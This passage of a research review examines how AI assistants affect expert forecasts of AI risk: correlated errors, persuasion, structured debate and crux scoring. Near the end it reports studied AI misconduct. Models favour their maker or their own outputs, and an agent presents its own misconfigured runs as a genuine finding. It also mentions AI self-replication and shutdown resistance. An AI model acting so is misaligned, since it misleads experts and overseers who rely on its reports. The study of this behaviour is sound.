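Group of 50 with the assistant: √(225 × (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 50)) = 10.7 points

Each expert's typical error has fallen by a quarter, but the group's has grown by more than half. Given the individual improvement, the group would have become more accurate only if the correlation between the experts' errors had stayed below about 0.19.

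These numbers are invented, and others give the opposite result. If the experts' errors had already been correlated at 0.3, perhaps because they all read the same papers, the group's error would have started at 11.2 points and the assistant would have reduced it slightly. If the assistant's own typical error were only 5 points, the group would do better than before even if everyone copied it. Losing independence is harmful when the assistant is less accurate than the group would have been without it. The best AI systems now match the best people in forecasting contests, so an assistant may be more accurate than the group, but nobody can check whether it is on a contested risk.

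*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives a simple formula for how strongly people would have to rely on an assistant to cause this much correlation between yes-or-no judgements. In the model, each member of a group follows a common source with probability π and otherwise judges independently. If the source is exactly as accurate as the members, the correlation between their votes is π². If people follow an assistant half the time, the correlation is therefore 0.25, and a group of any size is worth at most four independent judges.

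A shared assistant can make majority votes much less accurate. Suppose every member of a very large group is right 60% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is almost always right. Now suppose they share an assistant that is also right 60% of the time, and they follow it half the time and judge independently otherwise. Then 80% of them vote correctly when the assistant is right, but only 30% do when it is wrong. The majority therefore always sides with the assistant and is right just 60% of the time. No individual would notice a problem, because each member is still right 60% of the time. The majority could overrule a mistaken assistant only if members followed it less than about one time in six.

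### Would using different assistants help?

Having experts use assistants from different companies is a limited remedy, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Even unrelated models would match more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so progress in AI may be making models' errors more alike.

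A panel of models can therefore be worth much less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. (The "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.)

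Correlations are even higher for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 settled questions from Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three together provided about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

The real gap between models and people is probably smaller than the measured one. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answer 50% to everything have perfectly correlated errors even if they share no bias. The models are also old, and better forecasters might differ more in their remaining mistakes, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest the opposite.

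Using assistants from different developers somewhat reduces the correlation between their errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of models on true and false claims, using the models' internal activity to tell which claims they accepted. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family of models and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly differed, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another way of reading the activity, it was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. How often two models are wrong together depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation, so a group choosing a second assistant may gain more from an accurate one than from a different brand.

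### Do people who use AI become more alike?

Correlated models harm a group only if people adopt their errors. Most research on whether AI makes people more alike is about creative work, where there is no error to measure and researchers measure how much people's ideas overlap.

The most extreme result comes from an experiment on inventing toys, in which only 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with all of those produced without it, according to the review *AI and jobs* (2025). *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant convergence among people who used AI. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, a conference version of the same analysis, reports an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was stronger when the task restricted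 what people could propose.

Using more varied AI tools seems to keep a group's ideas more diverse. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that a population's ideas became less diverse as more people worked with the same AI agent, but that a mixture of agents preserved some of the diversity. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), writers who received suggestions from deliberately varied AI characters did not converge, although the study was small.

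Using AI can also remove differences between professionals that come from their training. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment in which 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed ideas for new products. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff proposed marketable ones. With AI, this difference disappeared and the proposals got better. This helped the company because each employee could now cover both sides, but a manager who asks both departments for their perspectives may now get the same one from each. People with AI picked the best of their own ideas about 37% of the time, compared with 50% for two-person teams without AI.

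People who all move towards the truth become more alike, so convergence isn't bad in itself. The *AI and jobs* review mentions a study of 52,000 chess players who improved with feedback from AI and converged on similar opening moves, perhaps partly because those moves were good. A group's accuracy depends on whether people's remaining errors are more alike, which studies of creative work can't measure.

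Forecasting studies have so far found no clear harm. In their trial, Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that AI advice made the group less accurate by reducing the diversity of predictions. Spiro looked for AI influence on Metaculus by comparing the crowd's forecasts on 179 questions just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with those a few months later. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' later answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. This result is weak reassurance, because the test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an influence of the estimated size, and few forecasters can have relied on ChatGPT in its first months.

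Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT existed, people and the models tended to make similar errors on the same topics. This comparison covers only five topics, but it suggests that models may learn biases from human writing. If so, an assistant would reinforce mistakes that experts already share, and its agreement would make the experts more confident.

### When the same assistant gives different answers

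People who share an assistant may also continue to differ because it doesn't give them all the same answer. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, each analyse 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human research teams had already analysed. Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code ran nearly three times as many versions of the analysis. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

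The agents' conclusions were easier to influence. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), the share was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, among agents urged to find support for the hypothesis than among agents told it was implausible. Merely telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made much less difference.

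Two experts with opposite views could each ask the same assistant for help and get an analysis that supports their own view. The group's opinions would stay varied, but the variety would come from how people phrased their requests and would add no new information. A chairperson who sees a wide spread of estimates can't assume that their errors are independent.

### Keeping judgements separate

The Good Judgment Project offers a useful comparison because some of its forecasters shared training and some shared a team. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined which forecasters were wrong together on 497 of the project's questions. Forecasters with the same training were wrong together no more often than those with different training. Members of the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people from different teams. Forecasters may not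 have been assigned to teams at random, so other similarities between teammates could explain the difference.

If the pattern holds for AI, an assistant that reminds every expert to find a comparison class should reduce their independence only slightly, while one that picks the class for them or supplies the evidence is riskier. Some shared error can be worth accepting, though, since working in teams made the project's forecasters considerably more accurate.

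Another safeguard is to collect people's judgements before they see the assistant's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this using ten datasets of decisions people had already made, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average.

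The procedure worked mainly because people often rejected correct AI advice that contradicted their own view. They accepted it only 34% of the time, whereas a second person independently reached the AI's correct answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than giving advice. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so some of the gain may come from consulting another human.

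A group of experts on a contested risk could first submit private estimates, then average them with the assistant's forecast. The assistant would not be able to correct individual members' mistakes, at least in the first round, but the group would know what its members thought before the assistant influenced them.

### AI as a mediator

An assistant can also work with the whole group at once. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind published experiments with the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people can reach agreement through fair and reasoned discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Small groups of people in Britain discussed political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age, through the system:

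1. Each member privately wrote an opinion.
2. A language model used the opinions to draft several statements that the whole group might support.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. The members rated the leading drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revised the statement in response, and the members judged the new versions.

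The 5,734 people in the experiments preferred the system's statements to ones by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The mediators were fellow participants, so this doesn't show that the system would beat a professional. The researchers also asked members for their positions before and after the exercise, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The team then repeated the exercise as an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public and found the same pattern.

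Questions such as the voting age are largely about values, and a compromise that most people can accept is valuable in itself. But a group that agrees on a probability of 5% is no better off than a divided one if the right figure is 20%. The system did not check facts, and it selects statements by whether people will endorse them, not by accuracy. This could favour vague statements. An expert who puts a risk at 1% and another who puts it at 30% could both endorse a statement that it "deserves serious attention", much as Sherman Kent's colleagues agreed on "serious possibility" while meaning very different odds.

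A mediator could still improve accuracy by exposing misunderstandings and bringing out facts that only one person knew. To test this, researchers would need to try the mediator on questions with known answers and score participants' probabilities before and after the discussion.

### AI as a persuader

One-to-one conversations with AI can change even firmly held beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, investigated why. They asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, explain their reasons, and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A GPT-4 model then argued against the theory over several messages. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time, with 1,290 people in all:

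| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly weakened the effect. In a second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, belief in the theory fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about it and by 1.4 points after one about something else, such as cats and dogs. A single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the full conversation's effect. People who trusted AI less changed their belief less, but still substantially.

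Costello and colleagues conclude that the AI persuades mainly by supplying relevant evidence, and that people might do as well if they had the same evidence themselves. The experiments support this, but most of the modified versions had 127 to 164 people, so the first experiment could have missed differences of less than about six points. The last version removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so it is unclear which of them mattered most.

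It is encouraging that people respond to evidence more than many psychologists had assumed, but this result is less informative about contested risks. The researchers counted a fall in belief as a success because the evidence clearly contradicts many popular conspiracy theories, and they decided in advance which side the AI would argue. On a contested risk, there are true and relevant facts on both sides. An assistant could use accurate facts to lower an expert's estimate from 20% to 10%, or other accurate facts to raise it to 30%. The size of the change would show only how persuasive the argument was.

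Persuasiveness and accuracy can conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that prompting models to give plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy on British political issues. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Experts may be harder to persuade than members of the public because most experts in a long-running dispute have probably heard the main counterarguments and found them weak. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, people who had found earlier counterarguments weak changed their minds less, although people who said they had heard many counterarguments changed theirs about as much as everyone else. If experts did change their estimates after talking to the same assistant, it would help to know which facts persuaded them and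 whether those facts were new to them. An expert who learns of an unfamiliar experiment has a reason to update, but one who is persuaded by a better-worded version of a familiar argument may only be copying the assistant's view of how much that argument should count.

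## Why do experts disagree about AI risk, and has structured debate narrowed the gap?

Experts' forecasts of AI risk depend heavily on how fast they assume AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, the ninth round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026 the institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert answered:

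| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

Superforecasters do not rate every AI risk lower than experts do. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public.

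Median forecasts also don't show how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts made up about half of the variation in their forecasts across all the panel's questions. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

The disagreement is greatest over the worst outcomes. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views. Critics suggested that the participants had not engaged enough, or that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for concern. The institute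 therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project.

### Eight weeks of organised argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe one from April and May 2023 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

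They forecast the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

The sceptics began by reading the case for concern, and most of them later attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. All participants debated on a private forum and had a call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

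| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five points, almost entirely because six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something that could have come from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. The study had no comparison group that forecast twice without debating, so nobody can say how much the debate contributed, but it was probably very little.

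Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's list of its opponents' best arguments closely matched the opponents' own list. Both groups, for example, listed the difficulty of killing everyone among the best arguments for low risk. The researchers judged the match themselves, and some participants still felt misunderstood, but these sceptics clearly knew the arguments they rejected.

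Scientists who collaborate with their opponents also rarely give up their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried such collaborations and found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Scientists can at least run experiments together to test their claims, which isn't possible for claims about the year 2100.

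The project chose people because they disagreed strongly, so its results may not apply to experts who are undecided.

### How to score a crux

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030. Participants gave the probability of each event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers could then work out the risk if it didn't happen, because the two risks, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the person's current estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues give this example of a good crux for a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%:

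Probability of the crux: 20%

Risk if it happens: 6.2%

Risk if it doesn't: 29.7%

Average: 0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

The value of information is the amount by which a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, a test of AI-written cruxes, measure uncertainty with a standard formula:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when the probability p is 50%, and 0 when it is 0% or 100%. For the concerned participant:

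Uncertainty now: H(25%) = 0.811

Expected uncertainty afterwards: 0.20 × H(6.2%) + 0.80 × H(29.7%) = 0.20 × 0.335 + 0.80 × 0.878 = 0.769

Value of information: 0.811 − 0.769 = 0.042

The crux would remove about 5% of the person's uncertainty, roughly as much as the median concerned participant's best crux. The median sceptic's best crux removed nearly 10%, but there was much less uncertainty to remove.

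A shocking event scores low if it is very unlikely. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk would rise to 1.3% if AI caused a series of increasingly deadly accidents by 2030, but they gave such a series only a 0.25% chance. The need for consistent probabilities also limits how much sceptics can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to evidence that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% accounts for the whole 0.1%.

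A crux can be valuable to two people without bringing them closer together. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and also gives the crux above a 20% chance of happening. The sceptic would move to 0.2% if it happened and 1.2% if it didn't. The two people are now 24 points apart.

Gap if it happens: 6.2 − 0.2 = 6.0 points

Gap if it doesn't: 29.7 − 1.2 = 28.5 points

Expected gap: 0.20 × 6.0 + 0.80 × 28.5 = 24 points

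The expected gap is the same as the current one, and this is true whatever numbers one chooses. Call the crux's probability q, the concerned person's current risk a, and the sceptic's b. Then:

Expected gap = q(a if yes − b if yes) + (1 − q)(a if no − b if no)

= [q(a if yes) + (1 − q)(a if no)] − [q(b if yes) + (1 − q)(b if no)]

= a − b

Two people who give a crux the same probability can't expect its answer to narrow their gap, although it may happen to do so. This is because each person's current estimate of the risk must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each answer, weighted by how likely they think that answer is. If one of the answers would make the sceptic the more worried of the two, the expected gap is larger than the current one.

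We can expect a crux to narrow the gap only if people disagree about how likely it is. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it doesn't. But Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They disagree only about the chance of such growth, so they will almost agree by 2030, when they know whether it has happened.

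The participants found nothing close to this. Their best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave such a finding a 25% chance, and the median sceptic 1%. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' median risk estimate tenfold, to 1%, but the concerned group's would be 25%.

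Several popular topics, including faster US economic growth and compulsory testing of AI models, were worthless as cruxes for the median member of each group. The sceptics' most informative crux was whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk. One of the concerned group's best was whether respected alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, would change their minds.

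### Is the problem that experts don't know the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that might escape control. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
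|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Many of the experts did not know basic ideas from AI safety research. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement.

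The evidence for this is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, which would produce the same correlation. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

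Field also had the experts read a short passage, such as a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell or a news article that did not mention catastrophe. None of the passages clearly changed their views.

Arguments seem to affect newcomers more than experts. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend and Soares co-wrote the study, so the size of the effect is unreliable, but the pattern fits the other results.

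An assistant could therefore help experts who have not come across the main arguments by explaining them. It would probably have done little for the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and afterwards still put the risk at about 0.1%.

### What would help with each source of disagreement?

**Speed of change.** Both groups in the collaboration thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a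 more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

More evidence should narrow disagreement about how fast AI is improving, because anyone can observe its progress. An assistant could help by recording each expert's short-term forecasts and pointing out when events contradict them, since experts have tended to underestimate progress. But agreement about speed may not bring agreement about risk. In 2023 the median sceptic said that AI solving new mathematical problems by 2030 would leave the risk at 0.12%, while the concerned group's median for the same scenario was 20%.

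Experts can also agree on short-term forecasts for opposite reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes panel members who saw the rush to build data centres as a bubble and others who expected AI to raise companies' revenues enormously. An assistant that compared only their forecasts would miss this difference in reasoning.

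**Trust in long arguments.** Sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Some concerned participants replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Small differences at each step can produce a large gap at the end:

Five steps, each 50% likely: 0.5⁵ = 3%

Five steps, each 80% likely: 0.8⁵ = 33%

Better logic can help with part of this disagreement. Each step's probability should assume that the earlier steps have happened, and the total should include other routes to the same outcome. An assistant could check both, then ask each expert for a probability at every step to find where they disagree. But logic can't settle how far to trust an argument whose steps all look reasonable when nobody has been able to test them. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger, so evidence of how AI systems behave would help more.

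Even that evidence can be ambiguous. If a test shows an AI system resisting shutdown, a worried expert may imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic may assume its behaviour only technically met the test's definition. Before the test, an assistant could describe several borderline cases and ask both experts which would count as resistance.

The sceptics expected society to notice dangers and control them in time, but the concerned group feared that competition would make AI companies reckless. The same dispute appeared in the 2026 survey, where some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill 10% of humanity.

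Three concerned participants have already lowered their estimates because of the political reaction to GPT-4. An assistant could track new laws and companies' safety practices. It could also separate two questions that experts easily confuse: whether a law would reduce the risk, and what its passage would reveal about the risk. A government may pass a strict law because AI has become frightening, so an expert could reasonably think the law helps and still raise their estimate when it passes.

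People who argue about "AI catastrophe" may have different events in mind. An assistant could easily catch this by asking each expert exactly what they are forecasting. But differing definitions explain only part of the gap. When the researchers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' median forecasts were still far apart, at 1% and 32%.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, for a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being. This question changed both the period and the outcomes, so we can't tell which change did more to narrow the gap. The sceptics seem to see serious danger from AI, but mostly after 2100.

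A single probability can also hide what an expert means. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness. It gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six, and a single number conceals that range. An assistant could ask experts for a range as well as their best estimate. Two experts who say 1% and 20% may then find that their ranges overlap.

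Karger and colleagues suggest that people in the 2022 tournament looked for evidence that confirmed their views, because nobody would soon prove their long-range forecasts wrong. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. But people who sincerely expect the danger to come later would also forecast this way.

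If experts are defending a position, neither more evidence nor better logic will help much, and an assistant could make matters worse by finding more support for each side. An assistant could help more easily where peers' opinions are important cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would follow their peers mainly because a peer's change of mind would signal new information. An assistant could report that information so experts can judge it themselves.

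### Could AI find better cruxes?

The participants may have missed the best cruxes, and a language model can suggest hundreds more in minutes. To test whether such suggestions are any good, Dai and colleagues gave eight models recent news about 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and asked each model for a crux that would have an answer within a month. They then measured how far the market's probability moved when the answer arrived.

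The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.016 on the value-of-information scale, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random and 0.129 for picking the best moment with hindsight. Knowing how its cruxes had turned out still improved other AI forecasters' Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. More capable models also tended to propose better cruxes, so the newest ones may do better. But this method depends on a market that reacts to news within days, so it does not suit a risk that may occur decades from now.

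Models are also poor at predicting the sources of a disagreement. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models forecast basketball games and world events several times each, and asked them in advance which factual questions the forecasts would disagree about. The predictions matched the real disagreements less often than if the researchers had paired the two lists at random. On whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, a model predicted that its forecasts would disagree about the company's cash reserves, but they also disagreed about how much a rival's recent bankruptcy mattered. The researchers found such differences by having a model compare finished forecasts two at a time. Most of the models were small, so stronger ones may predict their disagreements better.

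An assistant for experts could likewise read what two people have written and look for factual claims on which they differ. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of reasons that panel members gave for their forecasts, so there is plenty of material. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, examines whether language models can organise the information, structure the debate and propose experiments in a scientific dispute.

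Once the assistant had found a possible crux, it could ask both experts how likely it is to be true, and how their estimate of the risk would change if it turned out to be true or false. If they gave it the same probability, each might still learn something from finding out, but they should look for a different question to bring them closer together.

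## Can an AI system give impartial advice about the risks of AI?

An AI assistant that looks for cruxes in the dispute about AI risk may not be impartial. The company that built it has a stake in what people believe about AI and could pass that bias on through training. The model also learned from what people have written, and people who worry about AI risk have probably written far more about it than people who give it no thought. The assistant may also be sycophantic, telling each user what they seem to want to hear.

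A model could have all of these faults without having aims of its own. A separate worry is that it has aims nobody intended, such as staying in use, and slants its advice to serve them. The evidence and remedies for these two problems are different.

### What models say about the risk

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. AI researchers had answered the same question in an earlier survey.

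| | Median | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 241 AI models | 10% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 0% to 70% |

The models agreed with one another far more than the researchers did. Kauk thinks they are probably repeating published opinion, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Someone who consults an assistant may therefore get the impression of a consensus that does not exist among people. At most one model in twenty gave an estimate below 3.5%, although the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended with a median estimate of 0.12% on a similar question.

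This doesn't prove that the training text favours the worried side. The models' median lies between the researchers' median and their mean of 16.2%, so it could be a fair summary of what people have said. But a single number near 10% doesn't show how much those people disagree.

The estimates varied somewhat with the type of model. Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than models from American developers. A typical model's estimate also rose with price, from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Expensive models are usually more capable, so they may understand the danger better, or they may just have absorbed more of the same literature. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their estimates but raised the upper end of their plausible range.

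Kauk used one English wording and told the models nothing about the user. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model gives a different probability of AI catastrophe to a worried researcher than to a sceptical one. Such a test would be quick and easy to run, because Kauk's whole survey took 3,330 requests in one day.

### Does an assistant favour its maker?

It is hard to predict whether a company's interests would raise or lower an estimate of AI risk. A company may want people to believe that its products are safe, but it may also gain from a reputation for building something powerful and dangerous more carefully than its rivals. The models' estimates of the risk are twice the researchers' median, so the industry has evidently not trained them to deny it.

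Favouritism is easier to detect when a question mentions a particular company. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models the same question several times and changed only a detail that should not affect the answer:

| Task | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the chance that the AI bubble will burst | The AI company in which the user might invest | Claude models favoured Anthropic, their maker. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google |
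| Estimate the chance that language models will lead to human-level AI | The company tagged in a critical tweet | The same pattern |
| Grade a set of written answers | The name of the model that had supposedly written them | Claude and GPT agents both gave higher marks to answers labelled as the work of more capable models |

In the bubble task, Claude models estimated a lower chance of a crash when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic than when the user was considering one in OpenAI. Their reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest, but rarely as something that had affected the estimate. In the grading task, one model had written all the answers, but Claude's agent gave higher marks to those labelled as an older Claude model's than to those labelled as GPT-4o's. OpenAI's agent favoured the answers labelled as GPT-4o's on one of two sets. Telling the agents to grade fairly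 removed the bias from Claude's agent but not from OpenAI's.

Many of these biases were small. The researchers also developed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude models first, so the results can't be used to rank the companies. But an irrelevant name changed the answer to the bubble question, which is close to the kind of forecast an expert on AI might request.

Other tests found favouritism in some companies' models. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how models discuss news stories about their own maker and about other companies. xAI's models scored 0.15, where 1 would mean being entirely favourable to their maker and entirely unfavourable to the others. *Relative Bias* (2025) put ten sensitive questions about Meta to several models and found that Meta's chatbot answered differently from the rest, while the freely downloadable version of the same model did not. The difference may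 therefore come from something Meta added to the chatbot, such as hidden instructions. This test detects unusual answers, though, which are not necessarily biased.

### Does it favour its own work?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of employees, and that they preferred their own output to better human work. An earlier paper, *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, reported a similar preference when GPT-4 was a leading model, and found that GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognising its own text.

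An assistant that drafts an assessment of AI risk is therefore a poor judge of whether a human critic's version is better. It may also misjudge evidence it produced itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch's tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An expert who relied on that finding would have underestimated the models.

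### Does it agree with whoever is asking?

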